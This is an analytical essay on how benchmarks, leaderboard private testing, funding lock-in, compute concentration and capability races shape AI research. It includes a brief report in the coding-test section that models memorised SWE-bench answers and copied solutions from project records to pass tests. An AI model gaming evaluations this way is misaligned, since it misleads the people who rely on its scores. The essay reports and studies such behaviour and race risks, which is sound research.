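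In a commentary on Donoho that Lotfi and colleagues quote, the machine learning researcher Benjamin Recht describes the whole practice as "a massively parallel genetic algorithm". A genetic algorithm searches for solutions to a problem by scoring a population of candidates, discarding the worst and replacing them with altered copies of the best. Recht adds that the field "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible". Hill climbing means making a small change, keeping it if the score goes up, and repeating. This isn't possible in a project that will produce no measurable gain for its first five years.

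The comparison is inexact because a genetic algorithm makes its changes at random, while researchers usually have some reason to expect theirs to work. Much of the rise in scores therefore belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. The selection term covers only other groups' tendency to build on the methods that score best. The score influences both terms, since researchers also use it to decide which of their own changes to keep.

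AI agents can now do some of the work of improving benchmark scores. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent receives a research task, the original paper and code, and a verified baseline, then has 12 hours on eight powerful graphics processors to "hill-climb the metrics". The operator withholds the test data from the agent and runs the final evaluation. People still choose the metric, but the agent designs and interprets the experiments.

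It is less clear whether the loop favours any particular kind of method. Donoho thinks other architectures that were easier to explain and needed less computing power could have matched AlexNet's gain in 2012. If one of them had won the contest, the investment would have gone to methods derived from it instead. *Benchmarking Culture* (Recht, 2026) likewise attributes today's use of neural networks over other methods to the ImageNet contest. That would make deep learning a case of lock-in. But Koch and Peterson's history suggests that the luck of one contest mattered less, since a method that gains unusually much from data and computing power might have prevailed eventually, whoever won in 2012.

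Nobody can rerun the contest to find out, but scores could have kept rising under either explanation. If benchmarks drive the field towards anything, it is more likely to be higher scores on whatever people measure than one particular technology.

### Ideas that score badly at first

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the loop's successes hide a drawback. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which refers to a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. Jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals, for instance, became part of the middle ear. In AI, researchers found that graphics processors, which engineers had developed to draw images on screens, made it practical to train large neural networks. U-Net, a network for marking out structures in medical images, became the core of programs that generate pictures.

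Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmark culture makes ideas less likely to survive long enough to find a second use. They call this an "exaptation tax" and give several historical cases.

Around 2000, support vector machines, another method of learning to classify things, did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and most of the field turned to them. Neural networks overtook them after optimisation methods improved and researchers had more data and graphics processors. Lotfi and colleagues call the shift to support vector machines "locally rational but ultimately misleading". The benchmarks accurately measured what worked on the computers of 2000 but were a poor guide to what would work on the computers of 2012, though it is hard to see how any test could have measured that.

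The LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory for processing sequences, appeared in 1997 and gathered citations slowly for a decade. It later powered widely used voice assistants. *Running Fast Standing Still*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers eventually found the 1997 design outscored newer models on language benchmarks once they tuned its settings properly. The item also describes recent information-retrieval models that failed to beat one from 2009, and a 2018 study in which the first generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, matched its successors when it had more computation for tuning. Careless comparisons had hidden how well these old ideas performed by the field's own measure, and stricter benchmarking would have helped them.

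Researchers had proposed neural methods for machine translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated for many years. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually vindicated the neural approach, but they attribute the delay to the software, data and engineering that had developed around statistical methods.

Machine translation research also produced the attention mechanism, which lets a model weigh different parts of its input. This mechanism led to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Lotfi and colleagues credit this to a translation community that had kept its own standards for decades. But they also say that this community judged its work by benchmarks. Several communities with different tests may preserve a good deal of variety, even if a single leaderboard for everyone would not.

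All of these ideas eventually succeeded, and Lotfi and colleagues concede that the alternatives which never did cannot be observed. They compare their position to conservation biology, where nobody can say which extinct species would have proved essential, but many people still accept the case for protecting diversity. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, though they grant that computing costs, the organisation of the industry and agreement on methods that work all contribute.

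A neglected idea usually survives in print, so the analogy with extinction is too strong. The mathematics of backpropagation, the procedure by which neural networks learn, first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis that did not mention neural networks. AI researchers took it up widely in the 1980s. The group of people who know how to make an unfashionable idea work disappears sooner than the idea itself. The cases are therefore better evidence that ideas are delayed than that they are permanently lost, and they don't show how much of the delay came from benchmarks and how much from slow computers.

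### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Once a high rank is worth money, benchmarks also change what developers do. The best-documented example is Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, π. The probability that model i beats model j is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), so a model with twice its opponent's strength should win two-thirds of the time.

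*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million battles between models on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site allowed a few companies to test several variants of a model in private and publish only the result they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories, and they suspect that only certain providers knew private testing was possible.

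To see what a provider could gain from multiple entries, researchers entered two identical copies of one model on a leaderboard under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

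Private variants also earn the provider data, since every battle gives it a real user's question. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received less than a third combined.

Singh and colleagues then measured how much such data improve a model's scores. They trained the same mid-sized model three times, with arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from arena users, with another AI model as the judge. The win rate against a fixed opponent was 23.5% with no arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, so it more than doubled overall. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not rise (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

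Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model learned the arena's peculiarities rather than improving in general. The experiment shows that arena data can raise arena-style scores without improving academic knowledge. But real people wrote the questions, and a model that answers them better may well be more useful to those people. The experiment also shows what a company could gain from the data, though companies' actual gains may differ. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and they disclose this.

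Developers also care about judgements other than arena votes. Recht recalls in his 2026 essay that Meta overhauled its AI division after one of its models did badly in evaluations and with users.

### Picking the best of 27 variants

A company can gain from private testing even if none of its variants is better than the others. Suppose 27 variants have the same ability, and each measured score equals that ability plus independent, normally distributed noise. The chance that one variant scores less than m standard deviations above its true ability is Φ(m), the share of a normal distribution below m. The chance that all 27 do so is Φ(m)²⁷, which equals one half when Φ(m) is about 0.975 and m is about 1.95. The median of the highest score is therefore about 1.95 standard deviations above the true ability, and its average is about 2.0 above.

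A company that publishes only the best of the 27 results will, on average, report a score two standard deviations too high. The two identical copies in Singh and colleagues' experiment each had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% intervals, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 21 points on average. That is more than the 17-point range that contained four other models. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their two summaries are inconsistent. One gives about 100 points for ten variants, and the other gives about 50 points for twenty.

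The noise in different variants' scores may not be independent. On a fixed test, variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so an unlucky set of questions hurts them all. Choosing the best variant cannot exploit luck that they share. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

| Variants tested | Gain if independent | Gain if ρ = 0.46 | Gain if ρ = 0.92 |
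|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.84 | 0.71 |

The gains are in standard deviations of the noise. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured the two correlations in a single family of related models. They got 0.46 when they treated individual questions as a random sample, and 0.92 when they treated the subject areas of one test that way. In their illustrative scenarios, a lead must clear the same statistical threshold after 27 correlated attempts as after 5 to 19 independent ones. In the arena, different visitors test each variant with different questions, so the noise is probably closer to independent than on a fixed test.

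Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming nobody had secretly tested variants. Hidden selection can therefore overturn few claims that the higher model is better, because few had statistical support even without it.

When developers copy the top model and the top few are effectively tied, chance decides which one they copy. Biologists call this kind of change drift, and it has no consistent direction. The choice of tests is another source of chance. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes how a method can look superior on one set of tasks and ordinary on another. Benchmarks can give the field a steady direction only when the differences between models or methods are large enough to show up repeatedly.

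### The end of two coding tests

Another problem with fixed tests is that a model may have seen the answers. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, consists of real problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix that passes automated tests it cannot see. OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems and in 2024 released a selection of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it whenever they launched a major model.

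In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised others to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions. One test required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

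Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A flawless programmer who didn't know the hidden tests might therefore score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%.

Some of the models' successes on SWE-bench Verified came from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software, which had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google, all could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. OpenAI considers the early gains on the test a strong sign of progress. Near the maximum score, however, a developer could make further gains more easily with a model that remembered the answers than with one that programmed better. This is extremal Goodhart, in which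 a proxy works over the ordinary range but fails at the top. The research institute Epoch AI now marks the test "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and the same thing happened. Within eight months the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken according to AI-assisted checks and 34.1% according to human engineers, and it withdrew its recommendation.

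A score of 80.3% is higher than the share of tasks that either check did not flag as broken, so the models must have passed some of the flagged tasks. They could have done so without cheating, because some of the faulty tests accepted incomplete fixes. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

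The episode counts against the strong claim about drives. A company that competes on these tests examined them, published their faults and asked its rivals to abandon them, so participants can evidently change the selection rule. But the first replacement had the same basic design, with automatically graded problems from existing software projects. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests for the purpose. It also points to GDPval, where professionals write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. Such tests take more work to build and run, which is a disadvantage when everyone has access to a test that is easier to run.

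### Evidence that the scores measured something

Despite these faults, the record of benchmarks suggests that high scores are meaningful. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that researchers broke the main statistical rule for using benchmarks, which is to lock the test data away. People who consult the data repeatedly will end up choosing methods that happen to suit those particular examples. Machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet and competed on it for years.

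*Train test split* (2025) recounts how Recht and several colleagues checked the results from a widely used test set. They built a new test set by the same procedure and ran years of published models on it. The models that had done best on the old test also did best on the new one, which left Recht "frankly flabbergasted".

Hardt describes the same pattern across different datasets. The ranking of models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely agrees with their ranking on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the important models of the period on it from scratch, and the ranking was again the same. Scores do not carry over between datasets, but researchers who copy the top models need only the ranking to be right. Selection by benchmark therefore did spread better methods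 in image classification.

Donoho argues more broadly that progress seems notably slower in fields that lack shared data, shared code or public challenges. In much medical research, for example, researchers cannot share patients' records. In the decades before deep learning, public challenges had also brought computers from poor to human-level performance at recognising faces, fingerprints and voices. Donoho does not measure how fast different fields advance, so his claim is an informed judgement. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of pull requests*, agrees that the practice works very well, and complains that his colleagues would rather devise more statistical tests than find out why.

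Lotfi and colleagues don't dispute the success, but they argue that benchmarks "harvested" ideas that a more tolerant research culture had produced, and that neural networks survived long unfashionable periods only because a few people kept working on them. This is plausible, but benchmarks may still have been the best available way to choose among the ideas once they existed.

Hardt himself doubts that the reassuring results for images extend to language models. These models train on vast amounts of internet text, so nobody outside the company that developed a model knows how much its training has prepared it for a test. Developers also combine many tests into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

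But language models have also succeeded at tasks for which there was no answer to memorise. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Benchmarks were only one influence on Claude's development, so the proof cannot show how much they contributed. It does show that a field which selects its models largely by score can produce models that do more than score well on tests.

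### Tasks that a computer can check

A computer can check a formal proof completely and can at least run a program against tests. It has no comparable way to judge a legal strategy or a history book. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. (They are not wholly independent of the critics above, since Narayanan is a co-author of Lotfi's paper and Kapoor of Singh's.)

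Selection by score is one way research could come to favor tasks that can be checked automatically. An agent that needs half an hour to make a change and test it automatically can complete 24 rounds in the 12 hours that *Automating ML for Science* allows. If a panel of experts needed a week to judge each result, 24 rounds would take almost half a year. Techniques for checkable tasks would then improve faster and give other groups more to copy, even if researchers cared equally about both kinds of work.

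Another possible explanation is that open-ended work is harder for AI to learn. It is also harder to measure, so AI could be improving at it without any chart clearly showing the improvement. To show that selection is the cause, one would need evidence that laboratories put less effort into open-ended tasks because they cannot score them. Neither the benchmark histories nor the leaderboard audits provide that evidence.

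Chatbot Arena is a partial counterexample. Its visitors can ask anything they like, and companies have competed hard for their votes. Once someone finds a way to score open-ended quality, people compete on the score. But such a score is a much looser proxy for quality than a proof checker's result is for correctness, which leaves more room for the kinds of gains that Singh and colleagues found.

Lotfi and colleagues are most worried about safety. People have to work out the standards for whether an AI system is aligned with human values, and they disagree, whereas it is a fact whether a photograph contains a bird, and the rules of Go are fixed before anyone plays. Even for fairness, a narrower idea, researchers have shown that several reasonable definitions cannot all hold at once. A field used to raising benchmark scores may settle on whichever definition first comes with a convenient score.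 The contrast is less sharp than Lotfi and colleagues make it, because parts of safety are also matters of fact that testers can check, such as whether an agent deleted files it was told to leave alone.

Safety benchmarks may partly measure general capability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which European Commission researchers review about 100 critical studies, cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks rise strongly with general capability. A developer could then appear to make its models safer just by making them more capable. The review adds that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risks. OpenAI could retract its advice on a coding test within months, but legislators would need far longer to replace a measure written into law.

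Leaderboards may already be losing influence over how people judge commercial products. Recht argues that programmers judge coding agents by their own experience, while managers judge them by what they hope the agents will do. He also argues that the future of generative AI will depend on what people are willing to pay for.

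## How funding and computing power favour some research directions

Training a large model takes chips, electricity and skilled staff, so the people who pay for these help decide which lines of research continue. They often have good reason to back an approach that is already popular, because it comes with working software, suitable chips and graduates who know how to use it, all of which make the next project cheaper and more likely to succeed. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

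*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) summarises the economist Brian Arthur's 1989 theory of lock-in, in which a design can become locked in even if a rival would be better with equally many users. Its examples include the QWERTY keyboard, which was designed to stop typewriters from jamming and survived into the computer age because so many typists had already learned it. Early military demand similarly favoured a type of nuclear reactor that was less suitable for civilian use.

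*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a similar loop in AI. Companies with more computing power can train better models, which attract customers whose payments fund more computing power.

### The urn example

Suppose two approaches of equal merit start with one grant each, and each approach's chance of getting the next grant equals its share of all grants so far. Mathematicians picture this as an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

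Each approach has an equal chance of winning the first new grant, and the winner then holds two of the three grants. A particular approach therefore has a 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 chance of winning the first two new grants. It also has a 1/3 chance of winning neither, which leaves a 1/3 chance that each approach wins one. Likewise, after 100 new grants, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely. In the long run, there is a 20% chance that one approach holds more than 90% of the grants, and a 10% chance that both hold between 45% and 55%.

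The shares also settle down. The first new grant moves them from 50–50 to 67–33, but after 100 new grants the next one moves them by less than a percentage point. The shares had no tendency towards the division they settle at, because an approach with 70% of the grants receives 70% of new ones on average, which keeps its expected share at 70%. Someone who arrived late and saw a stable division might think it reflected the merits of the two approaches.

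The larger approach may also attract more than its proportional share of new grants. Suppose two approaches start with one grant each, and the chance of winning the next grant is proportional to the square of the number already held. An approach that leads by two grants to one then has an 80% chance of winning the next, and one that leads by three to one has a 90% chance. Eventually one approach wins every new grant. There is a 54% chance that the approach that wins the first new grant also wins all the others.

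If one approach is better, the result depends on how strong the feedback is. The last column of this table shows the case where funders would be twice as likely to choose the better approach if both approaches had the same number of grants.

| Chance of winning the next grant | Equal merit | One approach twice as attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to grants held | Any final split is equally likely | The better approach always ends up with nearly everything |
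| Proportional to the square of grants held | One approach takes nearly everything, and each is equally likely to be the one | The better approach takes nearly everything 80% of the time, the worse one 20% |

Lock-in can therefore be very strong and still arbitrary. If the field had a drive towards one technology, that technology would win every time history were rerun. AI research has happened only once, so we can't tell from deep learning's dominance whether it would win again. But with the stronger feedback, one approach crowds out the other in every rerun, even if the winner differs. A field could therefore have a drive towards concentration without having one towards any particular technology.

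All the funders in this example follow the same rule. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and developing an alternative. Most have an incentive to improve the dominant one, so the alternative is underdeveloped when tastes or prices suddenly shift in its favour. Researchers with different expectations and preferences could continue developing the alternative, so replacing the participants in this model would change the outcome.

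### The hardware lottery

An approach may attract more than its share of support partly because it runs well on the available chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are a prominent example of a research direction favoured by computing power, because they became practical on a large scale only with graphics processors. These chips perform many simple calculations at once, and training a neural network consists mostly of such calculations. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that in earlier decades the AI industry had bet heavily on expert systems, which apply rules supplied by human specialists.

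Rerunning the urn can produce a different winner, but if AI research were rerun alongside the same games industry, neural networks would probably win again, because people who wanted to play games paid for the graphics processors. Even the processors may not have been much of an accident. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that for many years hardware designers mainly made transistors smaller and ran more of them in parallel. If cheap parallel computing was coming anyway, methods that could exploit it had an advantage that nobody in AI research controlled. That advantage resembles a drive more than a lottery, though it came from outside the field.

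Hooker expects specialised chips to make it increasingly costly to leave "the beaten path". *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to language models, suggesting that chips optimised for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing one word after another. However, many text diffusion models are themselves transformers, so a method that needed quite different calculations would be at a greater disadvantage.

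Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* recommends that they write software for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, which would give manufacturers a market. But some of the companies that train leading models also supply chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. A company that develops both models and chips has little reason to design chips for methods it doesn't use.

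### Who builds the leading models

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. Universities produced one on their own and five with companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models for reasons such as record performance or frequent citation, so the figures describe the leaders of the field better than the field as a whole.

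*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers from academic institutions and 1,425 from companies on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Universities still do most of the published research on these models, but they build very few of the leading ones. They also cannot easily reconstruct the leading models, because developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code.

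Staff and equipment are both moving to industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new doctoral graduates in AI go straight to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that companies own a growing share of the most powerful machines, though academics can rent time on some of them.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more, and that they are more insular and more focused on recent work. In the terms of the Price equation, funding covaries with the spread of ideas. But companies may choose to fund researchers whose work would have attracted attention anyway.

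### Whether research has narrowed

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure how the range of AI research had changed. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted to a public archive by August 2020, and used subject labels and typical vocabulary to pick out about 110,000 on AI. An algorithm then grouped words that often appear in the same abstracts into topics. They removed the uninformative topics, which left 557.

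They measured diversity in three ways:

- **Balance** describes how evenly research is spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher number means more concentration. Four equal topics score 0.25, while one topic with 70% and three with 10% each score 0.52.
- **Weitzman diversity** arranges topics in a family tree, with those that often occur together on neighbouring branches, and adds up the lengths of the branches. It ignores how much research each topic attracts.
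- **Rao–Stirling diversity** combines popularity and distance. It is roughly the average distance between two topics drawn at random, where popular topics are more likely to be drawn.

Two measures of diversity in AI research, balance and Rao–Stirling diversity, rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, and levelled off from 2017. The share of research on the most popular topics fell until about 2017 and then began to grow. These trends are better evidence that diversity stopped increasing than that it fell.

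Papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest on all three measures, even when Klinger and colleagues compared samples of equal size. They dealt more often with advertising, product recommendations and graphics processors, and less often with medicine, law and ethics. A few large companies, such as Google and Microsoft, seemed to account for much of the difference. Some of the most prestigious American universities, including Stanford and MIT, also published on a narrow range of topics.

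The evidence that individual organisations narrowed their research is weak. Klinger and colleagues examined 118 of the most active organisations from 2018 to 2020. All twelve of their estimates using balance or Rao–Stirling diversity showed a downward trend, but only two were statistically significant at the 5% level. Weitzman diversity appeared to rise.

Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed rather than showed that companies influence the direction of the whole field. They also concede that some academic diversity may be due to inertia, or to a lack of the skills and equipment needed for the best methods, in which case losing it would be an improvement.

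More recent data show a longer decline, though for computer science as a whole. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, about 440,000 of them in computer science. They compared the scientific terms in random pairs of papers from each year, scoring the difference from 0 for identical use to 1 for no overlap. The average difference between computer science papers fell almost in a straight line over the decade, while mathematics and physics stayed level. They attribute the fall to the growing concentration on deep learning and generative AI. The fall began long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021.

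That fall could have happened without AI research becoming any narrower. Suppose the average distance between two AI papers stays at 0.90, and the average for all other pairs of computer science papers stays at 0.95. If AI grows from 20% to 60% of computer science papers, the share of pairs with two AI papers rises from 4% to 36%, and the overall average distance falls from 0.948 to 0.932.

Topics can also change while methods stay the same. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that between 2020 and 2025 AI research moved from model scale and basic perception towards agents, safety and models that handle several kinds of data. Much of this newer work still uses large neural networks. None of these studies measures the variety of methods separately from the variety of topics, which researchers would need to do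 to detect lock-in.

### Money already promised

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). This includes $1.3 trillion in future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Not all of it is for data centres. By comparison, all of these companies except Oracle had together spent about $1.1 trillion on AI infrastructure since 2023, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

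AI developers that depend on other companies' data centres have also made large spending commitments. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. But its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and $213.8 billion of the commitments is subject to conditions or rights to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

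The company has an ordinary commercial reason to sign long contracts. It told investors that computing power bought on short contracts "currently costs significantly more", and it blamed its $567 million operating loss for the quarter mainly on this extra cost.

Long-term contracts for computing power raise the cost of slowing down. A hypothetical laboratory earns $6 billion a quarter and can rent computing power for $5 billion a quarter, or for $4 billion a quarter under a ten-year contract. If it rents by the quarter, a three-month pause loses $6 billion in revenue but saves $5 billion in rent, for a net cost of $1 billion. Under the ten-year contract, the laboratory must pay the rent even while paused, so the same pause costs the full $6 billion.

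A real slowdown would usually cost less than this. A laboratory that delayed training a new model could keep selling its existing ones, and could use the spare chips for safety tests or rent them out. Its contracts commit it to paying for a large amount of computing power, but not to a particular model or release date.

The people who signed these contracts chose to do so, but their successors would inherit the payments. A new chief executive who cared less about growth would still need to find the money, and the obvious way is to sell more AI services. The commitments meet part of the definition of a drive because the pressure they create would persist under people with other aims. Companies can still escape that pressure by renegotiating the contracts or going bankrupt.

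### Whether the field converged because scaling works

People may fund large neural networks simply because scaling works, meaning that models improve as developers give them more data and computing power. Each funder could have examined the evidence and reached this conclusion independently. Money, chips and staff would then be concentrated on the same research as under lock-in.

Leads in AI research have not been permanent, at least when much less money was involved than today. Industry backed expert systems in the 1980s, and support vector machines were the popular choice around 2000. Increasing returns should have protected both, but neural networks overtook them.

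Whether an approach counts as successful also depends on what its funders want. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead a field to adopt goals without good scientific, engineering or social justification. One of their examples is OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Funders who mainly wanted models that were easy to explain, or that used little electricity, might have judged scaling less successful.

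The evidence on size itself is mixed. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that growth alone doesn't show whether buyers were responding to results or copying one another. It also reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), because its developers selected the training data more carefully. Models can evidently be improved without making them larger, but both of these are large neural networks, so the comparison provides little evidence about approaches outside deep learning.

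Comparing China with the United States is close to rerunning history with different funders and a different government. China produced 30 notable models in 2025 and the United States produced 50. China's leading laboratories also build large neural networks, as one would expect if scaling works. But Chinese and American researchers read the same papers and use similar hardware, so the two cases are far from independent.

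A better test would be to fund several neglected approaches generously for some years, including engineers to write software and adapt chips for them, and then compare each approach with deep learning at the same level of total investment. If the alternatives still lagged, that would support the view that deep learning won on merit. If they caught up as investment grew, increasing returns would better explain deep learning's lead.

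Researchers could also study cases where funding shifts for reasons unrelated to merit, such as a chip shortage or a change in government policy. If people returned to their earlier approach once the disruption ended, they probably had good reasons for preferring it, whereas staying with the new one would make the choice of approach look more like an accident.

Falling returns would provide another test of whether funders follow results. If spending on larger models began to bring less improvement than the same money spent elsewhere, funders who had been following results would move their money fairly soon. If funders instead kept paying for larger models because they already had the chips, staff and contracts, that would be evidence of lock-in.

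## Races between AI laboratories in models and experiments

Laboratories choose how fast to pursue a research direction as well as which one to pursue. A laboratory that spends three months testing a new model for dangers may lose customers, or its technical lead, to a rival that skips the tests. Researchers call this kind of competition a capability race. Data on how much safety work laboratories give up for speed are hard to get, so most research on races relies on mathematical models and, more recently, simple experiments.

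### Giving up safety to get ahead

Many later models of AI races refer back to the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, differences in skill affect who wins more than cutting precautions can.

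A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have chosen the same safety level s, and neither knows how skilled anyone is. Each has a 1/2 chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(2e). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

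With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team then has a 25% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 50% if both kept to full safety. They can't stay at full safety without an agreement, because a team facing a fully safe rival gains twice as much from a small cut in safety as it loses.

Armstrong and colleagues give general formulas for any number of teams and for three levels of information. With µ = 1, the formulas produce these chances of disaster:

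| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does. The risk is also higher when teams have information about skill levels than when they have none, because a team that knows it is unskilled can win only by taking large risks. When all skills are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a leader that is only slightly ahead takes almost no precautions.

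Extra teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be one of the unskilled teams that take risks. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

The teams in this model reason about their rivals, and no team copies or replaces another. Their aims also matter a great deal, since at e = 0 every team chooses full safety, however many teams there are. But a positive e need not mean hatred, because a team that wants the profits of winning also has a positive e. Replacing its managers with others who want the same profits would leave the risk unchanged.

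### The prisoner's dilemma and its critics

Arguments about AI races often rely on a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the version they attribute to people who want their country to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that matches the most competent people in every kind of mental work. Each cell gives a country's own payoff first and its rival's second. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

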